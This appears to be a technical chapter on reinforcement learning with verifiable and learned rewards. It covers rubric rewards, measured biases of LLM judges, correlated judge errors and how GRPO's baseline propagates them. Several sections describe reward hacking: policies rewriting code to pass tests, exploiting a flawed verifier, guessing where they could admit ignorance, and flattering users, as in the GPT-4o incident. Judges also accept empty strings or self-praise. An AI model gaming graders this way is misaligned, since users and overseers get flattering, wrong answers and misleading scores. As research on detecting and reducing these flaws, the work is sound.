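A check gives the policy no direction until at least one response passes. If each response to a prompt has a 10% chance of passing, a group of 16 contains at least one success 81% of the time. At a 1% chance, this falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to under 2%. A reward model can score one failed attempt above another, so it has an advantage on tasks the policy cannot yet do.

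R1-Zero started from a base model trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits this training for the plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select from. Some of the web pages in the pretraining data also contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add them on purpose, but they may have passed on some of what those models had learned. Leaving preference data out of the reinforcement learning therefore does not guarantee that such data had no influence on the policy.

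Models with the same initial success rate can improve by very different amounts when trained with checked rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. They trained each for 500 steps on synthetic arithmetic problems, with rewards for correct answers. The earliest versions hardly improved. Two versions both started at 3.5% accuracy, but the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%.

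Those two versions passed equally often at the start, so the number of successes to reinforce cannot explain the gap. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct calculation, but only the calculation is worth reinforcing. The later version's few successes may plausibly have come from a sound method more often, though the accuracy figures alone cannot show this.

Starting from a stronger model also helps when the policy can already succeed. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR from a preference-trained model and from the weaker model that preceded it. Both reached the same reward on the GSM8K training problems, but the weaker one moved further from its starting point, and stronger starting models usually did better on new problems. In this case, preference training made the check more useful, which counts against the idea that checks simply replace preference training.

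### What the check ignores

Programmers who ask for a bug fix usually want a small change that they can review, but tests don't measure the size of the change. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 22,000 faulty programs from coding competitions, with a prompt that told it to correct the code without rewriting everything. A reward of 1 for passing the tests raised the model's success rate, but it learned to rewrite the program from scratch. Fine-tuning on human fixes instead produced small edits that often failed to remove the bug.

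To get both, they trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human fixes from the policy's. The reward for a fix is

R = (1 if it passes the tests, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. A fix that passes and looks human, with D = 0.9, earns 0.9. One that passes but replaces the whole program might earn 0.1, and one that fails earns nothing however human it looks. Training updates the discriminator along with the policy, so a habit that gives the policy away soon stops paying.

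This method raised the success rate from 50% to 65%, about as high as the tests alone did, while keeping edits close in size to those in human fixes. Rewarding only resemblance to human fixes did not improve correctness. Human examples supplied the quality that the tests missed, without any comparisons between responses, so a gap in a check is not always a reason to collect preferences. However, the evidence covers one fairly small model on short competition programs, and edit size is only a rough measure of what a programmer values, since some bugs warrant a rewrite.

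The discriminator also helped when the check was wrong. On a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier, the policy trained on the check alone ended up exploiting the flaw, while the combined reward raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little exploitation. The claim that the check is accurate failed here, but human examples partly compensated because exploits don't resemble the way people solve the puzzle.

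RLVR seems to do less harm than supervised fine-tuning to a model's behaviour outside the trained task. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on either mathematics or programming, then measured 15 other behaviours, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, agreement with a user's mistaken views, and bias. These measures changed by an average of 1.53 percentage points, up or down, after RLVR, and by 4.96 points after supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks.

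| Result for 60 pairs of model and behaviour | RLVR | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the original | 47 | 32 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |
| Shifted | 3 | 18 |

After RLVR, Llama-3.1-8B refused more prompts designed to get around its safety training and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also gave more made-up answers to questions it should have declined.

This supports the claim that the check's blind spots are mostly harmless, but the evidence has limits. The four models had all been through alignment training, so the results show only that RLVR preserves existing good behaviour. A margin of 5 points is wide for something like refusing dangerous requests. Each figure also averages the mathematics and programming runs, which could hide shifts in opposite directions. RLVR also included a KL penalty that kept the policy near its original behaviour. When Elcock and colleagues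 added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning in two of the models, average drift fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points at the strongest setting, so some of RLVR's good results may be due to the penalty rather than the check.

The results on bug fixes and on general behaviour are compatible. Rewriting a program is one way to pass its tests, so the reward pushed the policy towards rewriting in every batch. Refusing a dangerous request does not affect a mathematics score, so training did not push the policy to change that behaviour. Training is therefore most likely to damage qualities that belong to the trained task and that the policy can sacrifice for a higher pass rate. Lambert and colleagues saw a mild version of this trade-off when some of their smaller models reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the version they released, but did worse on other benchmarks.

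### Right-or-wrong scoring and guessing

A check can also ignore whether the model admits that it doesn't know, as the invented answers of Llama-3.1-8B suggest. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a policy with a 20% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

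When only correct answers earn reward, GRPO pushes the policy to guess rather than admit ignorance. If one response in a group of eight is a lucky guess and the other seven admit ignorance, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each admission gets −0.38. If nobody guesses correctly, all eight advantages are zero. An admission can never have a positive advantage, because its reward is always the lowest possible. A wrong guess gets the same reward as an admission, so there is no penalty for guessing.

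Subtracting points for wrong answers changes when a model should guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and admitting that it doesn't know earns 0, guessing raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. Developers have to choose c, and the right value is different for a trivia game and a question about drug doses.

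A calibration reward avoids that choice by asking the policy to state its confidence q along with its answer. One version uses the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts:

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. If the answer has a probability p of passing, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and its value is then p². Suppose p is 0.3. Stating 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.4. Because p² grows with p, the policy also still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

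Both remedies use the same answer key as before, so guessing is a reason to score the check's result differently, not to return to human preferences. The checker's mistakes still affect both remedies, because the policy learns the probability that its answer will pass rather than the probability that it is correct. If the checker rejects a tenth of correct answers, the policy should learn to state 90% confidence even in an answer that is certain to be correct.

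The link to Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour is only suggestive. The other three models also trained on right-or-wrong rewards but showed no clear increase in invented answers. The arithmetic shows which behaviour the reward favours, but the reward applies only to answers to the training questions. If these are mathematics problems with definite answers, the policy may learn to guess at mathematics and still admit ignorance elsewhere.

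### Whether the check does the teaching

A higher score after RLVR may not mean that the policy learned from the check. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report these figures in their survey and add that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

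*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) randomly assigns each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Right and wrong answers therefore both have an average advantage of zero, so the reward can't steer the policy towards correct answers. Any improvement must have another source, which could be the training algorithm, the benchmark or the model itself.

In the algorithm-based explanation, the improvement comes from GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose clipping stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by a fifth. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is impossible to reach, so clipping would limit only decreases, at 0.72. Random updates would then no longer cancel out, and tokens that were already likely would become likelier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code. If this habit is correlated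 with correct answers, strengthening it would raise accuracy without any information about which answers are correct.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. It finds the bias from clipping too small to explain the gains, reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the policy's output less varied. Its explanation is that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes and do little damage.

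*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes gains from spurious rewards to the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that it had seen many of the problems in pretraining. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for signs of memorization inside the model and reports that specific layers cause a switch from reasoning to recall. But it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, including any that the model really learned to solve, so the method partly assumes its conclusion.

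Leaked answers cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues also found such gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. The gains appeared only in versions of OLMo-2 from the last phase of its training, which used selected high-quality and task-focused texts. In versions from earlier in training, correct rewards could help, but random ones did little.

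To separate the model from its responses, they took one version from each side of the switch and trained both on exactly the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Each combination had 16 runs:

| Which version wrote the responses | Which version trained on them | Accuracy at the start | Best run at the end | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |
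| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 points |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 points |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 points |

The later version gained more from either set of responses, so the number of wrong answers that happen to get a reward can't be the full explanation. Another experiment replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run got above 23% without it. The instruction apparently brought out a way of working that the model already had, and some random sequences of rewards happened to strengthen it.

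The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. In the combination whose best run reached 80.0%, that run accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points of average gain, so the other 15 runs barely improved on average. A developer would also need an answer key to know which of the 16 models to keep, and using one brings back the information that the random reward left out.

Random rewards are therefore no substitute for a check, but their effects make gains from RLVR harder to interpret. When a model has already seen the problems, or has a skill it seldom uses, much of the improvement may come from eliciting what it learned in pretraining. R1-Zero's 62-point rise on the AIME is far larger than any gain from random rewards on MATH-500, though the comparison is loose because the models and tests differ. Gupta and Joshi recommend training a control model on random rewards, using benchmarks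 newer than the model, and testing more than one model family. Few studies can currently meet the last condition. Of the 46 in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

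## Reward models and LLM judges, and the biases they carry

For tasks that no rule can grade, developers use a learned reward, which is a score from a trained model. That model may be a reward model or an LLM judge, a language model prompted or further trained to grade responses. Both can score almost any text, but they can also give a response a high score because it is long, neatly formatted or confidently worded.

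### What each kind of judge receives and returns

| Source of the reward | Input besides the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One response | A number on no fixed scale |
| Judge with a reference | One response and a reference answer | Right or wrong, or a rating |
| Judge without a reference | One response | A rating, for example from 1 to 10 |
| Pairwise judge | Two responses | The better one, or a tie |
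| Rubric judge | One response and a list of criteria | The criteria that the response meets |

A judge given a reference answer only has to recognise whether the model's answer means the same thing, which often takes less knowledge than answering the question. Without a reference, the judge has to know the answer or work it out. A pairwise judge returns no score, so using it with GRPO takes an extra step, such as Damani and colleagues' comparison with a human-written story.

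*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can give contradictory verdicts on the same answers, depending on whether it scores them one at a time or compares them directly.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric splits a grade into yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight. The rubric reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets:

r(x, y) = [w₁c₁(x, y) + … + w_k c_k(x, y)] / (w₁ + … + w_k)

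Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula gives the RLVR reward.

The main statement of the method is by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One of their questions concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. Three of its criteria, slightly shortened, show how the formula works with the weights that they used in training:

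| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why only a partial correction is safe at first | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the blood values mean severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **1.3/2.0 = 0.65** | **1.0/2.0 = 0.50** |

Response B states the wrong dose but still receives half the reward, whereas answer matching would give it none. If the judge mistakenly credits response A with the explanation, response A's reward rises from 0.65 to 1.

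Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write a rubric from reference answers for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best rubric method outperformed training on the same judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

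A smaller experiment with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| Training | Score on 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
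| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer to the plain rating raised the score by 7.8 points, and replacing the plain rating with a rubric raised it by 8.1. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the rating with a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points. Using the reference and the rubric together did best, so much of the rubric's value seems to come from the expert knowledge in it.

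The winning method shows the judge all the criteria and asks for one overall rating instead of using the weighted formula. Gunjal and colleagues found this less brittle than a fixed sum. The weights also mattered little. In a further test, rubrics scored 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so some of the gain on HealthBench may reflect that judge's biases. The GPQA-Diamond result is less vulnerable to this bias because its questions have an answer key.

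### The case for learned rewards

No rule could have scored those medical conversations, and imitating expert answers worked worse than training with any of the judges. Judges also recognise correct answers that rules reject. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a rule for checking mathematics answers with a blind manual audit of 200 responses. The rule and the audit disagreed on five responses, all of which gave the right answer but not in the box that the rule checked. Six LLM judges given the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99 on the same policy's responses.

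Some learned rewards are less tolerant of differences in format. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Bias, noise, ignorance and bad rubrics

A judge can give the wrong score for several reasons. Suppose it has to choose between two answers to the question "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11?"

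- **Noise:** the judge picks a different answer when it grades the same pair again, with no pattern. Averaging over repeated grades reduces this.
- **Incompetence:** the judge picks 0.11 because it has the arithmetic wrong, however the answers are phrased.
- **Bias:** the judge picks 0.9 when both answers are plain, but switches to 0.11 when that answer begins with "Undoubtedly".
- **A bad rubric:** one of the criteria rewards a confident tone, and the judge applies it correctly.

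Judge bias is therefore a tendency to score a response by a feature that is not part of its quality, or by the way it is presented. The test is to change that feature, hold the quality fixed and see whether the verdict moves in a predictable direction. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, argue that earlier benchmarks blurred this line by counting plain mistakes as bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum:

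judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

This leaves no separate place for incompetence, which is systematic like bias but depends on the content of the response.

Flaws in a rubric are easy to mistake for errors by the judge. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled version of "emulsifiers", affect solubility, and its rubric gives credit for explaining their effect. A judge that applied this criterion faithfully would mark down a response for pointing out that immulcifiers don't exist.

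A small bias does limited harm in a one-off evaluation, but training reinforces whatever raises the score. Training against a reward model for too long can therefore lower the reference reward, an effect called overoptimization. *RubricArmor* (2026) credits the classic result to Gao and colleagues.

### Measuring length, position, format and flattery

According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges agreed well with people but were biased by the order and length of the responses and by whether the judge had written them. JudgeBiasBench, a March 2026 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests 12 biases in 11 LLM judges and 7 reward models.

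Zhou and colleagues start from pairs of responses with recorded human preferences. To test for a bias towards flattery, they have a language model rewrite the worse response to agree with or flatter the user and remove any such language from the better one, leaving the rest unchanged. A stronger model then re-examines the pair, and they discard it if the better response no longer looks better. To test for position bias, they swap the order of the responses. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. If a judge gets 80 pairs right and then misjudges 20 of them, its rate is 25%.

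| Judge | Length | Format | Flattery | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 45.8% |
| Auto-J-13B (trained to judge) | 73.8% | 61.9% | 50.3% | 15.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | – |
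| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (reward model) | 22.2% | 46.8% | 13.6% | – |

**Length.** Every judge sometimes abandoned a correct verdict when the worse response was made longer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This suggests that judges respond to the word count itself, while people don't consider every long text wordy.

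**Position bias**, where the order of the responses affects the verdict, occurs in judges that compare responses. A reward model scores each response alone, so order can't affect its scores. Qwen3-8B lost almost half of its correct verdicts when the better response moved from first place to second.

Headings and bold type mislead several reward models more than any other cue does. Across the seven reward models, they flipped 20.4% to 50.2% of correct verdicts, depending on the model.

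**Flattery.** The rates range from 8.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 50.3% for Auto-J-13B. They matter because, for almost any prompt, a policy can produce a wrong answer that agrees with the user.

These rates probably overstate the bias of the best judges. If an added feature pulled verdicts only towards the worse response, hardly any wrong verdicts would become right. Across all the biases, 1,149 of Auto-J-13B's verdicts went from right to wrong and 201 from wrong to right, a clear pull towards the worse response. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291. For the newer Skywork model in the table, they were 288 and 243, a difference that chance could explain. Much of the change in strong judges' verdicts therefore looks like inconsistency on close pairs, or a side effect of the rewriting. The judges in the study are also a generation or more behind the frontier models of late 2026.

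### Self-preference

A judge has a self-preference bias if it scores its own responses higher than they deserve. High scores alone don't prove this bias, since the responses may deserve them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments of the same responses.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas. They measured how often a judge marks responses that fail a criterion as passing. They then divided the rate for the judge's own failures by the rate for unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

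On IFEval, the set of checkable instructions, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. Qwen3-235B's ratio was 1.30, so it wrongly passed its own failures 30% more often. The ratios were larger on LiveCodeBench, where the judge decides whether a program passes a given test. Most were between 1 and 2.3, but GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio probably compares two small rates.

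Some of this may come from misunderstanding rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a programming problem writes a faulty program and may then approve it for the same reason. This explanation applies less to counting commas, and the ratios there are indeed smaller.

HealthBench has no program to check responses, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. GPT-5 overestimated its own performance by about 4 points, and self-preference moved some models' scores by as much as 10 points. Yet several judges, including both Llama models, scored their own responses more harshly than those of other models. Comparing responses directly produced much more self-preference than using rubrics or plain ratings.

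Hiding who wrote a response may not do much to reduce a judge's preference for its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it, and telling judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. By contrast, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared without labels. Their ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a shared list, so the material had no writing style. When the sets were labelled, judges raised the scores of anything marked as their own and lowered the scores of anything marked as another model's, even when the label was false.

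The two results are consistent if self-preference depends mainly on wording. A medical answer keeps its author's style after the name is removed, but a list of selected constraints has no such style. This explanation would also fit research cited in *Who Judges Matters* that links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge.

### Self-praise and empty answers

Self-praise is a response's claim that it is correct, thorough or fully compliant with the instructions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a rubric judge can give high scores to self-praising responses, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations that fooled the judge. Few measurements show how large this bias is. Wang and colleagues study it in detail, but they built it into their judge by giving a bonus of 0.5 to any response that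 praises itself, so their figures don't show how strong the bias is in an ordinary judge.

The closest measurements are of responses that look like answers but have no content. Lyu and colleagues submitted 14 such fixed strings as answers to 471 mathematics problems, using judges that were also given the reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 69% of the problems and the words "Thought process:" on 86%. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct accepted a stock explanatory phrase containing no mathematical work on 90%. By contrast, xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model built for comparing answers, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems.

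A judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still fail this test. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B was more accurate on the policy's usual responses than the model it was fine-tuned from (0.979 versus 0.933), but it accepted the brace on 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the original.

### Where the biases come from

Some of these biases come from people's preferences. If labelers tend to choose the longer or neater of two responses, a reward model trained to predict their choices will learn that tendency too. The two Skywork reward models in the table are both Llama-3.1-8B models, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the newer series' robustness to more and better-filtered preference data. The newer model was less than half as sensitive to format as the older one, but just as sensitive to flattery. Cleaning preference data may remove some biases and leave others, perhaps because agreeing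 with people is harder to distinguish from helping them.

A judge's own training is another source of bias. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained specially to judge were generally more biased than general-purpose ones, and suggest that this training can teach them to rely on surface features. Size and age account for part of the gap. Selene-1-Mini, a judge with 8 billion parameters, had an overall rate of 23.9%, close to the 22.2% of the general-purpose Qwen3-8B.

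A judge relies more on surface features when it lacks the knowledge to tell which answer is right. One JudgeBiasBench test added invented details, such as extra decimal places, to the worse response. This flipped 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 75.1% of Auto-J-13B's.

Judges without a reference answer are the most vulnerable to bias. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which such a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, whose mistakes presumably looked more convincing. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A reference answer doesn't prevent every bias, though, since the judges that accepted an opening brace as an answer all had references.

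### When the approval comes from people

Using people's reactions directly, without a model to imitate them, doesn't avoid the problem. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

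OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and measured, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

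The account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. For example, the same update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, which may also have contributed. Still, the account shows that asking people whether they like a response is a poor way to detect a bias towards responses people like.

### Why nine judges are not nine votes

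If one judge is biased, developers might ask several and take a majority vote. This works well when the judges make mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

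The judges tended to fail on the same items. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges carry about as much information as

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. Kohli measured φ = 0.391 on the main dataset, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

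The vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Annotators often disagree on such items, so the results may be better on clearer tasks. But the judges' votes were also equivalent to only two independent votes on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between responses.

More capable judges are not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged between 91% and 93% of RewardBench pairs correctly. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from different companies. Ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent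 judges.

Some of the frontier models' shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, because a wrong label counts correct judgments as errors. The effective number of judges also doesn't measure accuracy. The three frontier models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ten weaker judges. Adding five open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups make errors on different items.

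The shared errors matter most for training when they push scores in the same direction. Averaging reduces an error that only one judge makes, but if all nine favour longer responses, that bias remains in the average.

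## How judge errors enter the group baseline

GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from that response's score. This cancels a judge error that raises every score in the group equally, but not one that favours some responses over others.

### Which errors cancel

Take a judge's score for response y to prompt x as the sum of true quality, bias and noise again, but split the bias into two terms:

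s(x, y) = q(x, y) + a(x) + b(x, y) + ε

where q is the true quality and ε the noise. The prompt term a(x) is an error common to every response to that prompt: a judge might mark all answers to medical questions half a point too low. The response term b(x, y) depends on a feature of the response, such as half a point extra for headings. The noise has no connection with the response.

Write g(y) for the gradient of log π(y | x), the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make response y more probable. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation, the update from one group is the average of (sᵢ − s̄) g(yᵢ), where s̄ is the group's mean score. Its expected value follows in four steps:

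1. Averaged over the policy's own responses, g is zero. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so raising some of them lowers others.
2. The average of s × g is therefore the covariance of the score with the gradient, Cov(s, g). It points towards responses that score above average.
3. The group mean contains G scores, each with weight 1/G. Subtracting the other responses' scores changes nothing on average, because they are independent of yᵢ. Subtracting the response's own share removes 1/G of the covariance.
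4. What remains is (1 − 1/G) Cov(s, g).

A quantity that is the same for every response has no covariance with anything, so the prompt term drops out. The noise drops out too, because it is unrelated to the response. The expected update is

(1 − 1/G) [Cov(q, g) + Cov(b, g)]

and the policy learns from true quality and from the response term, with equal weight per point of score. The factor in front is harmless. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that it is the only difference between the group mean and a baseline that leaves out the response's own score, and that the learning rate absorbs it in practice.

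Some judges that score poorly on a benchmark are therefore adequate for training. A judge that scores every answer to a hard question too low does no harm, provided it still ranks those answers correctly. A judge that is very accurate on average but slightly overrates answers with headings does worse here, because its error differs between answers in the same group.

To see how strongly such a fondness acts, take a policy with a single parameter, the log-odds of using headings. If a share f of its responses has headings, the expected push towards headings is

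(1 − 1/G) × f(1 − f) × (average score with headings − average score without)

Suppose responses with headings are 0.1 points worse on average, but the judge gives them 0.2 points extra. They then score 0.1 points higher, and training makes headings more common although they lower quality. If f is the share of responses with headings, the factor f(1 − f) is about 0.01 when f is 1% and 0.25 when f is 50%, so the push toward headings grows as they spread from a few responses to half of them. Once every response has headings, the bonus is the same for all and cancels like a prompt term, so nothing pushes the headings back out. A bonus for length has no such ceiling, because one response can always be longer than another.

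Noise cancels only on average, so in a single group it can give a good response a negative advantage, as *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows for judges that have to weigh the interests of several parties. If the noise is normally distributed and has the same standard deviation as the real differences in quality, a response one standard deviation above the mean of a group of eight gets a negative advantage about one time in seven. With noise twice as large, this rises to three times in ten. The same paper argues that a judge's weighting is least consistent where the parties disagree most, so the noise is worst on the prompts with the hardest trade-offs.

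### One verdict moves every advantage

In the earlier group of eight responses to a mathematics problem, two were correct. If a judge replaces the checker and also credits three wrong answers that share a feature, such as a confident opening, the rewards become five ones and three zeros. The mean rises from 0.25 to 0.625 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.484.

| Responses | Advantage with the checker | Advantage with the judge |
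|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong, with the feature | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong, without the feature | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The judge gave the correct answers the same scores as the checker did, but their advantage fell by more than half because the group mean rose. The wrong answers without the confident opening also kept the same score, and their penalty more than doubled. The three confident wrong answers have a total advantage of 2.32, compared with 1.55 for the two correct ones, so training on this group reinforces the confident opening more strongly than the right answer.

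A single judge error changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If the judge credits one wrong answer, the advantage of each correct answer falls from +1.73 to +1.29, and that of each of the five other wrong answers falls from −0.58 to −0.77. If the judge instead rejects one of the two correct answers, the other's advantage rises to +2.65 because it is the only answer credited.

Judge errors do the most damage on problems the policy cannot solve at all. With an accurate checker, all eight rewards are zero, so the group gives no training signal. If the judge accepts one wrong answer, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest a group of eight can produce. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers, independently of one another, would make at least one such mistake in 34% of these groups (1 − 0.95⁸). Random mistakes reinforce different wrong answers and largely cancel over time,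 but mistakes that depend on a feature of the answers all reinforce that feature, and the group has no correct answer to compete with it.

### Small differences become full-sized advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences between scores. Four scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.71 have a mean of 0.705 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give the same advantages. If four responses are equally good and a judge gives two of them an extra 0.01 for headings, GRPO reinforces the headings as strongly as it would reinforce two correct answers over two wrong ones.

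The best-known description of this problem comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images made from the same prompt. In their derivation, the size of the update contains the factor 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a small σ magnifies small differences between scores. They call the result an "illusory advantage" and blame the 1/σ factor for a form of reward hacking in which scores kept rising while the images got worse. Training on the reward model UnifiedReward made images unnaturally dark, and training on another, HPSv2, oversaturated the colours.

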